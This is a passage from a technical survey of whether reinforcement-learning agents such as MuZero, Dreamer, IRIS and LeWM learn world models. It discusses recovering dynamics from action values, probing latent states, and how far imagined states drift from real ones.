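With only the original goal, rooms L and R both have the entry 0.9, so any split of probability between them satisfies the equation. The second goal adds a row, making the columns (0.9, 0) for L and (0.9, 1) for R. The values of "left" are (0.9, 0), the same as L's column.

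P-learning starts from a guess $P_0$ and repeatedly corrects it in proportion to the error $MP-Q$. Letcher and colleagues proved that, with a small enough step size, it converges to

$$P_\infty=M^{+}Q+(I-M^{+}M)P_0,$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. The second term is the part of the initial guess that the goals do not constrain. It vanishes when $M$ has full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. In the one-goal maze, an initial guess that "left" leads to either room with equal probability already gives the right value of 0.9, so the algorithm has no error to correct and the guess never changes.

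### How many goals are enough

In a deterministic environment each action leads to a single state, so $Q(s,a)$ equals one column of $M$, and the matching column identifies the next state as long as all the columns are distinct. Letcher and colleagues proved that a single goal is enough to make them distinct for almost every reward function, meaning that if the rewards were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, two columns would be identical with probability zero. The maze's original goal is one of the exceptions, because its rewards are the same in both rooms.

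Learned action values are never exact, so the distance between columns also matters. The proof guarantees exact recovery if the error in $Q(s,a)$, summed over goals, is below $\Delta/(2(1+\gamma m))$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between any two columns, also summed over goals, and $m$ is the number of actions. In the two-goal maze, the closest pair is room L and the exit, whose column is (1, 0). They are 0.1 apart, so the guarantee requires a total error below about 0.018. An environment with millions of states and few goals would require far more accurate action values.

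Random transitions are harder, because $Q(s,a)$ is then a weighted average of columns, and different mixtures can have the same average. For example, an action that leads with equal probability to three dead ends, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step forever, has the same value as an action that always leads to the dead end with reward 1. Letcher and colleagues used a construction of this kind to show that, with only one reward function, knowing the action values for every policy and every discount factor would not be enough to determine the dynamics.

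In general, the dynamics can be recovered uniquely only if $M$ has full rank, which requires at least as many goals as states. With that many goals, almost every choice of reward functions works. Fewer goals are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. If each action can lead to at most $N$ states, $N-1$ goals are enough when those states are known and $2N-1$ when they are not, again for almost every choice of reward functions.

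### Models recovered from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on model-free agents, which had networks that predicted action values but no dynamics function. To check a recovered model, they trained a new policy entirely inside it and then ran that policy in the real environment on goals the original agent had never seen.

FourRooms is a grid world with 68 open cells. In the deterministic version, with random noise added to the rewards to keep the columns distinct, one goal was enough to recover the dynamics without error. In a windy version, where the agent moves in its chosen direction half the time and sideways otherwise, four goals brought the new policy within about 1% of the best possible return. Recovery was easier here because the method assumed that the agent could only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. In a third version, four cells teleport the agent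 to a random cell in the opposite room. Twenty goals brought the policy within about 0.1% of optimal there, although the general theorem requires 68. Each teleporter has 16 possible destinations, so the result for limited outcomes would lower the requirement to 31.

The guarantee has stricter conditions in continuous environments. If each goal gives reward only within a small region, the goals must together cover the whole state space. In practice, four goals were enough for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to bring its fingertip to any of four positions. Its action values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained in that model were nearly optimal at reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular velocity, although no training reward had depended on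 velocity.

In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target velocities. The models recovered from both agents were good, but they were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They therefore shared most of their errors, which may have come from the recovery method rather than from either agent.

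Some of the accuracy in these continuous tasks may also come from how the candidate model was initialized. The model predicted a change to add to the current state, and its initial predictions were close to zero. Predicting almost no change is already fairly accurate over a short time step, and P-learning keeps any part of the initial guess that the goals do not determine. But a model that predicted no change at all would be useless for planning, so the good policies show that the action values did supply information about what the actions do.

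More successful agents also yielded more accurate models. Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten times each, and found a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's return and the error of the model recovered from it. However, this result comes from one simple environment in which only the network size varied.

### Agents that can pursue any goal

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an accurate model of the environment can be computed from its policy. The computation uses only the agent's choices, not the action values that P-learning requires.

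The full argument appears in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), another version of the same paper. The environment must be finite and fully observed, with fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input and acts deterministically. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state next", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. The estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$ then satisfy

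$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door sometimes jams, and we want to know how often it opens. The agent takes a first action, $a$ or $b$, and then tries the door 100 times. It achieves its goal if it began with $a$ and gets through at most $r$ times, or if it began with $b$ and gets through more than $r$ times. A competent agent picks the action that goes with the more likely outcome, so it picks $a$ when $r=100$, and $b$ when $r=0$ unless the door hardly ever opens. If it switches from $b$ to $a$ at about $r=70$, the door opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on $\delta$.

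Richens and colleagues also proved that no such model can be recovered from an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered models whose average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption.

One objection is that the theorem assumes an extraordinarily capable agent. For a transition with probability one half and $\delta=0.1$, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only if the agent can handle goals with more than 5,500 subgoals. The proof uses only some of the possible goals, but Letcher and colleagues point out that the number it uses grows with the depth of the goals, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 100, the proof uses 200,000 goals.

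*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result, whose proof assumes a deterministic agent and a fully observed environment, to stochastic agents and partially observed environments. For stochastic agents in fully observed environments, the extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half and gives a weaker guarantee. The paper also shows that competence on a much smaller, though still exponentially growing, set of goals is enough.

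A more basic objection is to the word "contain". The theorem applies to any agent that behaves well enough, whatever its internal design, including a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and history. Such a table contains the information needed to reconstruct the environment, but it does not predict next states. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

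### Learning a state by predicting costs

Neither line of work studies an agent trained the way MuZero is. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero*, came closer by applying a MuZero-style method to a classical control problem. They gave a fuller analysis in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The true state $x_t$ changes linearly in response to a control input $u_t$, and the agent sees only a noisy linear measurement $y_t$:

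$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^{\top}Wx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t$$

Here $w_t$ and $v_t$ are Gaussian noise, and the cost $c_t$ is a negative reward. The method fits a quadratic function of the recent history of measurements and inputs to predict the total cost over the next few steps, minus the known cost of the inputs. Factoring that function gives the encoder. A second stage learns the latent dynamics, either by predicting the next latent state directly or, as in MuZero, by predicting future costs.

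Tian and colleagues proved that with enough data this yields a nearly optimal controller. The latent state approaches the best available estimate of $x_t$, up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, so a linear probe could read that estimate out. Several conditions have to hold:

- The system is stable, so that disturbances die out.
- The inputs can influence every part of the state.
- The measurements eventually reveal every part of the state.
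- Every part of the state eventually affects the cost.

The last condition serves the same purpose as a rich set of goals in P-learning. For example, the cost for a weight on a spring with friction might depend only on the weight's position. Velocity doesn't affect the current cost, but it changes the next position, so the latent state must include velocity to predict costs over two steps. The condition would fail if a variable never affected the cost, like the scoreboard digits in Pong.

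Tian and colleagues also found a weakness in MuZero-style dynamics learning. Costs can stay the same when the latent state is rotated or reflected, so a model trained to predict the cost one step ahead may put its predicted state in different coordinates from the encoder's. Suppose the latent state is a single number, the cost is its square, and the encoder gives 1 for the next moment. A dynamics function that predicts −1 still gets the cost right. If the true state then halves and the next input adds 1, it becomes 1.5, with a cost of 2.25, but the reflected model predicts −0.5, with a cost of 0.25.

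Tian and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead, which exposes this error, or aligning the coordinates in some other way. MuZero already trains on five-step unrolls, but this does not force its encoded and unrolled states into the same coordinates, because its networks are far more flexible than a linear model.

### A single game and a separate model

The theorem about general agents does not apply to MuZero, which normally trains on one game with one reward function and takes no goal as input. The result for linear systems does not apply either, because it assumes random inputs, linear dynamics, and an encoder learned separately from the dynamics. MuZero trains its encoder and dynamics together on data from its own play.

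The single-goal theorem for deterministic environments looks more promising for chess or Go, but the rewards in these games are far from random. If the scoring rules exclude draws, every Go position is either won or lost under perfect play, so exact values would sort all positions into just two groups, too few to tell one next position from another. Values for weaker play vary more, but the differences may be smaller than a trained network's errors. P-learning also needs a list of the true states, and Letcher and colleagues did not extend it to partially observed environments.

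An agent need not plan with the dynamics that can be recovered from its action values. The Reacher agents chose actions by comparing learned values and never predicted a next state. They could not pursue a target velocity until Letcher and colleagues extracted a model and trained a new policy inside it. MuZero does have a model, its dynamics function $g$, but P-learning would be applied to its value estimates instead. Those estimates could be accurate enough for real positions to recover the rules of a game, even if $g$ led the search to latent states that broke them.

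## Reading true variables out of latent states

Unlike P-learning, which uses only an agent's action values, probes use the agent's latent states. They usually estimate one true variable at a time, such as the height of the ball in Pong.

### Probes, scores and controls

A linear probe predicts the variable as a weighted sum of the latent state's entries, $\hat y=w^{\top}z+b$. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. Researchers usually score both kinds by

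$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

on data that the probe did not train on, where $\bar y$ is the variable's average. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. High scores can flatter. An $R^2$ of 0.85 still leaves a typical error of 39% of the variable's standard deviation.

A powerful probe may compute a variable itself, and a researcher may then wrongly credit the agent. A large enough network could locate a ball in a raw video frame, so if it can locate the ball from a latent state, that shows only that the encoder kept the necessary information. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so when it succeeds, the latent state must hold the variable in a simple form. Its failure is harder to interpret, because the agent's policy and dynamics networks are nonlinear and may use information that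 a linear probe can't extract.

A probe's score means little without controls:

- **Raw input.** The researcher trains the same probe on the observation itself. If it scores as well there, the encoder has not made the variable any easier to read.
- **Untrained network.** Even random weights pass on some information about the input, so the gap between a random and a trained network measures the effect of training.
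- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher pairs each latent state with a value from some other moment. A probe should now learn nothing, and a good score would point to a fault in the procedure. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error under this control.

An intervention is needed to test whether the agent uses the variable, because none of these controls can show this. The experimenter shifts the latent state along the probe's direction $w$ and observes what changes. In Pong, a shift towards "ball higher" should make the imagined ball appear higher without changing the score, and a shift of the same size in a random direction should not have that effect.

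### MuZero's map of MountainCar

The first close look at MuZero's latent states was *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), in which de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero on MountainCar with a latent state of only four numbers. They plotted the latent states instead of training a probe. They encoded the whole grid of positions and velocities and reduced the result to three dimensions with principal component analysis, a linear method that keeps the directions of greatest variation. De Vries and Voskuil report in a blog post that the plot keeps about 90% of the variance.

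The flat grid had become a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others, but largely intact. The map shows that MuZero kept most of the true state even though its loss does not require this. However, the encoder received the car's position and velocity directly as numbers, so a control using the raw input would have scored perfectly. The map does not show whether MuZero could have extracted the same variables from pixels.

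Some of the distortion may come from how MuZero rescales every latent state, setting its smallest entry to 0 and its largest to 1. In a state with four entries, that leaves only two free to vary at any point, just enough for a position and a velocity.

Value explains the most striking part of the warp. States with low value lay on one side of the latent space and states with high value on the other, even when they were neighbours in the original grid. A car with just enough speed reaches the top of the hill, while a slightly slower one rolls back and has to build up momentum again. Placing these two states far apart keeps the value function from changing too steeply, as Gelada and colleagues' bound requires. De Vries and colleagues instead describe the latent space as grouping states that are few steps apart. We can't distinguish the two descriptions in MountainCar, because it has one goal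 and one starting region, and states that are few steps apart also have similar values.

Few researchers have probed MuZero since. Guei and colleagues studied its latent states in five games, but they trained a decoder alongside the agent. No one seems to have published a measurement of how well a probe can read a variable such as the ball's velocity from an unmodified Atari MuZero. The best probing evidence comes from other agents.

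### Ball and paddle in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong, with 10,000 frames per game and true positions from the console's memory. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Zhang trained linear and nonlinear probes on every layer of both world models. For DIAMOND, the probes read the internal activations of the network that removes noise from the next frame. These are the best linear scores for Breakout:

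| Probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| World model, shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect paddle scores are weak evidence about the latent state, because raw pixels give equally good scores. The paddle slides along a single row, so each of its positions lights up a fixed set of pixels, and a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to locate it.

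The ball is a better test because its position is visible in the pixels, yet the linear probe on raw pixels does worse than guessing the average. A linear probe can read the ball's horizontal position from both world models' latent states. The size of the improvement is less certain because the pixel probe may have overfitted. A 64-by-64 colour frame contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe trained on only 8,000 frames. The shuffled-label scores of about −0.5 also suggest overfitting, since a probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.

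At 0.58, the typical error in the ball's vertical position is 65% of its standard deviation. Nonlinear probes hardly help, reaching 0.59 for IRIS and 0.63 for DIAMOND. This is a serious gap because the player has to be under the ball when it comes down. It may be specific to Breakout, though. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes reach about 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

In IRIS, probes of the compressor that turns each frame into 16 tokens already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the Transformer's layers raised this only to about 0.85. Zhang suggests that the compressor handles where things are and the Transformer how they move. This is plausible, but these probes could not test it because none tried to read a velocity. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so a researcher using only linear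 probes would have concluded that the layer held no information about the ball.

### Shifts along a probe's direction

To test whether IRIS uses these variables, Zhang shifted the Transformer's hidden states in Breakout by an amount $\alpha$ along each probe's direction and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions for the next token. The divergence grew with $|\alpha|$, with a correlation of 0.97 for both ball coordinates and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

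The correlation can't support that conclusion, because almost any direction would produce it. For small shifts along a unit vector $\hat w$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\hat w^{\top}F\hat w,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction in the hidden state. Unless the predictions are wholly insensitive to $\hat w$, the divergence grows with the square of the shift. If the shifts are evenly spread from zero up to some maximum, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or 0.97. The measured divergences were small, at most 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball at a shift of 40, so the approximation probably holds.

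Zhang doesn't report results for shifts along random directions, so the sixteenfold difference between paddle and ball suggests that the predictions are more sensitive to one direction than the other, but not that they are more sensitive to either than to a random direction. The experiment also measured only how much the predictions changed, not in what way. The evidence would have been much stronger if the shifted model had drawn the ball further to the right by about the expected distance.

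In another experiment, Zhang replaced IRIS's 16 tokens one at a time with zeros, an average or a random code. All three replacements disrupted IRIS's predictions most when the token covered the score and some of the bricks, changing about half of the predicted tokens. This shows that IRIS depends on that region, but replacing a whole token can't isolate a single variable.

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran the missing control on a much simpler model, a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs from a 192-number state. They edited this state once, to represent a change in one disc's velocity, and let the network run for 12 steps without new observations. The edit used only four directions, which they had fitted to the differences between hidden states with and without such a change.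 In two of three newly trained networks, the predicted motion followed the intended path closely enough to pass all the tests, and the third failed only on paths without collisions. Random edits of the same size did not pass in any of the three networks.

A velocity edit can have an effect that random edits lack. Position edits, however, failed the comparison with control edits, so checking only whether the prediction improved could have misled a researcher. The network had also trained on examples of edited motion, which may have made it unusually easy to edit.

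*Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a follow-up by the same pair, traced what happens to the edit afterwards. After one step, the original four directions held between 1% and 14% of the edit's squared size. Most of the edit had moved into other directions, which the researchers could predict by carrying the original four through the network's own dynamics. A direction that a probe finds at one step may therefore be the wrong one to read at the next.

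### Memory in DreamerV3

Other interventions change an agent's weights instead of its latent state. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the smallest part of DreamerV3 that can store a memory and act on it. The method uses gradient descent to choose which parameters to keep, leaving a small subnetwork called a "circuit". Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept the agent's full performance on the task. Sobotka then used them to edit the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%.

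This is causal evidence, which probes can't give. If editing a memory circuit changes what the agent does next, the agent's behaviour depends on that circuit. The 0.16% figure needs more careful interpretation, because a subnetwork that is sufficient for the task need not be what the full network relies on. Agents that had not finished training also improved when Sobotka removed everything except the same circuits. Choosing which weights to keep is therefore partly a way of training the agent, and some of a circuit's skill may come from the search for it.

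Probe results for DreamerV3 can also depend on which part of the model is probed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested linear probes at six places in four trained versions of the model. The probes could read the task variables well enough in all four versions only from the scores that define the encoder's distribution over codes. They failed in every version on the codes sampled from that distribution, on the memory vector $h_t$, and on the two together. DreamerV3's actor receives $h_t$ and the sampled codes, so information that a probe can read from the distribution may reach the actor in a much less accessible form, if at all.

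### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

The clearest demonstration of what probes miss comes from LeWM, which plans by moving its predicted end state towards the encoding of a goal image. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of it on PushT, a simulated task in which the agent must push a block to a target position and angle. Every version used the same planner, which sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted end states were closest to the goal's encoding, sampled again around those, and repeated this for 30 rounds.

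The versions differed only in their training losses. One added an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network to predict the action from two successive latent states. DA-LeWM added this loss and a goal-action loss, which trains another small network to predict a demonstrator's action from the current latent state and the goal's latent state. A version with four added losses also predicted rewards and values, but its targets for these were wrong because of a coordinate mismatch. The extra networks were used only in training, not in planning.

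| Version | State $R^2$ | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49% |
| With inverse-dynamics loss | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64% |
| With four added losses | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.41 | 93% |

A linear probe recovers the true state almost equally well from all four, but their success rates differ by 43 percentage points. Probes did detect outright collapse when Wang and colleagues removed the loss that keeps LeWM's encodings spread out. The state score fell to −6.14 and the success rate to 2%.

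A linear probe can recover the true variables from a latent state that is badly arranged for planning. Suppose the true state is a block's horizontal and vertical distance from its target, $(x,y)$, and the encoder outputs $(x,10y)$. A linear probe recovers both variables perfectly by dividing the second number by ten. But suppose a planner minimizes latent distance to the goal, and must choose between a plan that leaves the block 0.3 too high and one that leaves it 2 too far to the right. The latent distances are 3 and 2, so the planner picks the second plan, which leaves the block more than six times as far from the target.

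Wang and colleagues give a condition under which this can't happen. Let $\mu$ and $L$ be the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder stretches distances, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest gap between a predicted end state and the encoding of the real one. Then the real and latent distances from the goal satisfy

$$\mu\,c_{\text{real}}-\epsilon\;\le\;c_{\text{latent}}\;\le\;L\,c_{\text{real}}+\epsilon.$$

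The planner is guaranteed to prefer plan $i$ to plan $j$ if $\mu\,c_{\text{real}}^{(j)}>L\,c_{\text{real}}^{(i)}+2\epsilon$. In the example, $\mu=1$ and $L=10$, so even with perfect predictions the guarantee covers only pairs in which one plan is more than ten times worse than the other. A linear probe's score gives no information about the ratio of $L$ to $\mu$.

The rank agreement in the table tests the ordering directly. For each of 30 pairs of starts and goals, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random plans, ranked them by latent distance and by real distance in the simulator, and computed the correlation between the rankings. The inverse-dynamics loss raised this correlation from 0.28 to 0.42, probably because it ties movement in latent space to the agent's actions. In plain LeWM, the size of a latent step had almost no correlation with the size of the action (−0.03). Adding the loss raised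 that correlation to 0.38.

Rank agreement explains only part of the difference in success, though. The last three versions have almost the same agreement, but their success rates range from 64% to 93%. Among the 30 plans left at the end of the search, agreement was close to zero for every version, including the best. Latent distance guides the search towards good plans but doesn't identify the best of them. Neither the probes nor the rankings detect what the goal-action loss adds.

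The gap is also largest early in training. The table's figures come from one training run per version, each with a single pass through the data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with a published figure of 96% for ordinary LeWM. The state score also combines seven coordinates into a single number, so two versions with the same score could still differ in how well they encode the block's angle. These caveats don't make probe scores a good guide to planning, but they suggest that the 43-point spread may not be a permanent property of LeWM.

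MuZero and Dreamer do not plan by measuring distances to a goal. MuZero computes values from its latent states with a nonlinear network, which could easily undo a stretch as simple as the one in the example. Its planning still depends on whether that network gives the right values, and a separately trained probe can't show whether it does.

Probes of encoded states also fail to reveal errors in the dynamics function. Vakalis tested three LeWM models on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Probes read the robot's current speed from the encoded states with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. Vakalis then changed the robot's actions and compared the real effect on its speed five steps later with the effect each model predicted. The three models scored from −3.4 to −6.3, which is worse than predicting no effect at all. The probe itself measured these effects poorly, scoring only 0.13 to 0.20 even on encodings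 of the real outcomes. Five models of another design avoided such extreme errors, but their predicted outcomes were still less accurate than encodings of the real ones.

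## Imagined MuZero states compared with real ones

We can test whether MuZero's unrolled states track real ones by comparing two paths through latent space for a recorded episode. Encoding every observation gives the first path, $s^0_0, s^0_1, s^0_2,\dots$ Encoding only the first observation and then unrolling with the actions the agent took gives the second, $s^0_0, s^1_0, s^2_0,\dots$ The distance between $s^0_k$ and $s^k_0$ is the drift after $k$ steps. The comparison is cleanest in deterministic games, because in a game with chance events the same actions can lead to different futures, so even a perfect model would drift.

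### Separate paths in MountainCar

De Vries and colleagues ran this comparison on MountainCar, using the small MuZero agents whose encoded states formed a curved map of position and velocity. The unrolled states lay in a completely different region of the latent space from the encoded ones. They saw this repeatedly, in different experiments and training runs.

MuZero's loss allows such a split, but the prediction function then has to learn the value of each situation twice, once for the encoded state and once for the unrolled one. What it learns about one may not carry over to the other.

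The agents were tiny, with latent states of four or eight numbers. Their models were trained on unrolls of only three steps, while an episode could last 200. De Vries and Voskuil's team plotted the split in three dimensions but did not report a distance, so it is hard to say how much of the drift was there after three steps and how much built up later. When they added a loss that pulls unrolled states towards encoded ones, the paths stayed close together. A decoder loss had a similar but weaker effect.

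### Why distance can mislead

Suppose a latent state has two coordinates, and the value network outputs 10 times the first. The encoded state is (0.5, 0), so its value is 5. One model's unrolled state is (0.5, 1), which is a distance of 1 from the encoded state but still has a value of 5. Another model's unrolled state is (0.6, 0), which is only 0.1 away but has a value of 6. Judged by distance, the first model is ten times worse, but only the second gets the value wrong.

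The first model's error is harmless only if the second coordinate never affects the first. Suppose that at each step the dynamics function adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first, much as velocity changes position. The encoded state should then stay at (0.5, 0), but the first model's state moves to (0.6, 1) and then to (0.7, 1). Its value is wrong by 1 after one step and by 2 after two. So neither a correct value at one moment nor a large distance from the encoded state shows whether an unrolled state is a safe starting point for further planning.

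### Playing blindfolded

De Vries and colleagues also tested whether the agents could act on their unrolled states. In this "blindfold" test, the agent received a real observation only every so many steps and relied on its model in between. All the MuZero agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, more than three times the length of the unrolls they had trained on. This included the unmodified agents, even though their unrolled states lay far from the encoded ones.

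As the gap between observations grew, performance fell for every agent except one, which had a four-number latent state and used the loss that pulls unrolled states towards encoded ones. It still solved the task with 200 steps between observations. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so it was acting on the first observation alone.

That result comes from a single training run. The version with the same loss and an eight-number latent state did not match it, and de Vries and colleagues say that results varied strongly between runs. An agent can also succeed at MountainCar without knowing exactly where the car is, if it roughly times a few switches between pushing left and pushing right.

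The blindfold idea comes from *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019), which also used it in training. At each step, the agent saw a real observation with a fixed probability and otherwise saw its own model's output. Training adjusted the model and policy together only to increase reward, with no prediction loss. On a task that required swinging up a hanging pole and balancing it on a cart, agents that saw a tenth of the real observations still succeeded, and those that saw a twentieth succeeded about half the time.

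The resulting models were useful but visibly wrong. In one, the pole came to rest at a slant. A policy trained entirely inside that model could swing the real pole up, but the pole fell after a while. Freeman and colleagues point out that for the easier task of balancing a pole that is already upright, a controller designed for randomly chosen dynamics will often work on the real system. Passing a blindfold test therefore shows that the model's errors don't prevent control in that particular task, but it is weak evidence that the unrolled states are accurate.

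### Decoded boards and screens

Guei and colleagues made a much broader comparison, in 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15-by-15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Alongside each agent, they trained a decoder to turn latent states back into boards or frames, using both encoded states and the states from all five steps of the training unroll. Their networks had two or three residual blocks, compared with 16 in the original MuZero, and each search during training used 16 or 18 simulations. According to the first version of the study, *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the agents were Gumbel MuZero, a variant that can learn from such small searches.

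The decoder's loss shaped these latent states during training, so they are not plain MuZero states. The Atari agents also had a consistency loss, which matches unrolled states to encoded ones, but the board-game agents did not. Differences between the two groups could therefore come from the training as well as from the games.

| Game | Decoded from encoded states | Decoded after unrolling |
|---|---|---|
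| Go | Stones accurate | Clear for a few steps, blurry by step 20 |
| Gomoku | Some blurry stones in wrong places | Clear for a few steps, blurry by step 20 |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Paddle, bricks and score also blur |
| Ms. Pacman | No moving object clear | Pacman, ghosts and score blur |
| Pong | Ball blurry | Ball and score blur further |

Guei and colleagues then unrolled each game from its first state to its last, decoded every step, and plotted the decoded images with principal component analysis. In Go and Gomoku, the unrolled path followed the real one to the end of the game, despite some mistakes. In the three Atari games, the decoded path stayed close to the real one when each state was only five steps from a real observation, the same unroll length used in training, but diverged from it when the unroll started at the beginning of the game.

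Guei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how complex the observations look. Another explanation is that actions in board games carry much more information about the next state. A move in Gomoku specifies where the next stone will appear, and stones never move afterwards, so a dynamics function can reproduce the board by recording the actions. Go is harder because captures remove stones. In Breakout, "left" and "right" do not reveal where the ball is, so the model has to compute every bounce. Atari episodes also last for hundreds of steps, while most Gomoku games end after 30 to 40 moves.

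A missing object in a decoded frame doesn't prove that the latent state lacks it. The Breakout agent averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball, yet its decoded frames showed no ball even when they came from encoded states. Image quality also depended on the training settings. Breakout frames were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had less weight, and adding the consistency loss made them markedly clearer. An accurate decoded image is therefore better evidence about the latent state than an inaccurate one, though it still describes an agent that was trained to retain image information.

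### Errors in states, policies, values and rewards

Guei and colleagues also measured unrolling errors in 500 games from the end of each agent's training and 500 from the beginning. For each moment, they compared the encoded state with two unrolled ones, one starting five steps earlier and one starting at the beginning of the game. They used five measures:

- **Observations:** the mean squared error between the decoded image and the real one.
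- **Latent states:** the cosine similarity between the unrolled and encoded states, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths.
- **Policies:** the cross-entropy between the action probabilities computed from the two states.
- **Values:** the squared difference between the values computed from the two states.
- **Rewards:** the squared difference between the predicted and real rewards, in the Atari games only.

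The errors generally grew with longer unrolls, and grew less in board games than in Atari games, although the latent-state error in Go and the policy error in Breakout sometimes fell as the game went on. Errors were usually larger in games from early in training, which contain positions that the final agent no longer reaches. In both board games, the errors zigzagged from move to move and were higher for the second player's moves.

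The latent states themselves matched poorly. The plots show similarity as negative numbers, presumably because they follow the convention of the consistency loss, in which −1 is a perfect match. The real similarity can't be negative, because the entries of MuZero's latent states are never below 0. With the sign flipped, so that 1 is a perfect match, the similarity is roughly 0.57 in Go and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the Atari games. The researchers don't report how similar latent states from unrelated positions are, so we can't tell whether 0.57 means that the unrolled state still identifies the right position.

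Pixel errors, like Dreamer's reconstruction loss, give small objects little weight. The errors in Pong were tiny, around 0.001 or less, even though the decoded ball was blurry. Each frame is 96 by 96 pixels, so losing a ball that covers two of them adds at most about 0.0002 to the mean squared error.

Reward errors in Pong showed regular spikes, which Guei and colleagues attributed to timing. If the model predicts a point one step late, that counts as two full errors, one for the missing reward and one for the extra reward a step later. With a discount factor of 0.997, the delay changes the value of that point by only 0.3%, so it would hardly affect planning unless the search stopped between the two steps.

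The value errors are the most relevant to planning. In Gomoku the mean squared error levelled off at about 0.2. Values there run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so this could mean that the two values typically differ by about 0.45, or that they agree in 19 games out of 20 and name opposite winners in the other. A search would cope with these two cases very differently, but the average is the same for both. In Ms. Pacman, where scores run into the thousands, the plot of squared value errors needs a logarithmic scale that extends to a million, which corresponds to an error of 1,000 points.

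Errors in Breakout and Ms. Pacman also levelled off, after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues suggest that the model may be preventing them from growing indefinitely. Errors would also level off if the unrolled state had lost all information about the game, because even unrelated predictions can differ only by a limited amount.

Another limitation of policy and value errors is that both are measured against the agent's own encoded state. If the encoder misjudges a position and the unrolled state repeats the mistake, the measured error is zero. In one of their tests, on Gomoku, the researchers instead continued unrolling after the end of the game and compared the predicted values with the actual winner. The values remained accurate for about 10 steps past the end, twice the length of a training unroll, and then deteriorated.

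### Can planning correct the errors?

MuZero plays well despite these errors, and Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects them. They argue that because the search scores a move by the average value of many states below it in the search tree, some overestimates and underestimates should cancel.

To test this, they compared the average value along a stretch of the encoded path with the average along the unrolled path:

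$$E_N(t)=\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v^{0}_{t+n}-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v^{n}_{t}\right)^2$$

Here $v^n_t$ is the value after $n$ unrolled steps from time $t$. Larger values of $N$ represent deeper searches. In the board games, $N=15$ matches the average depth of a tree with 400 simulations, and $N=30$ matches that of a tree with more than 10,000.

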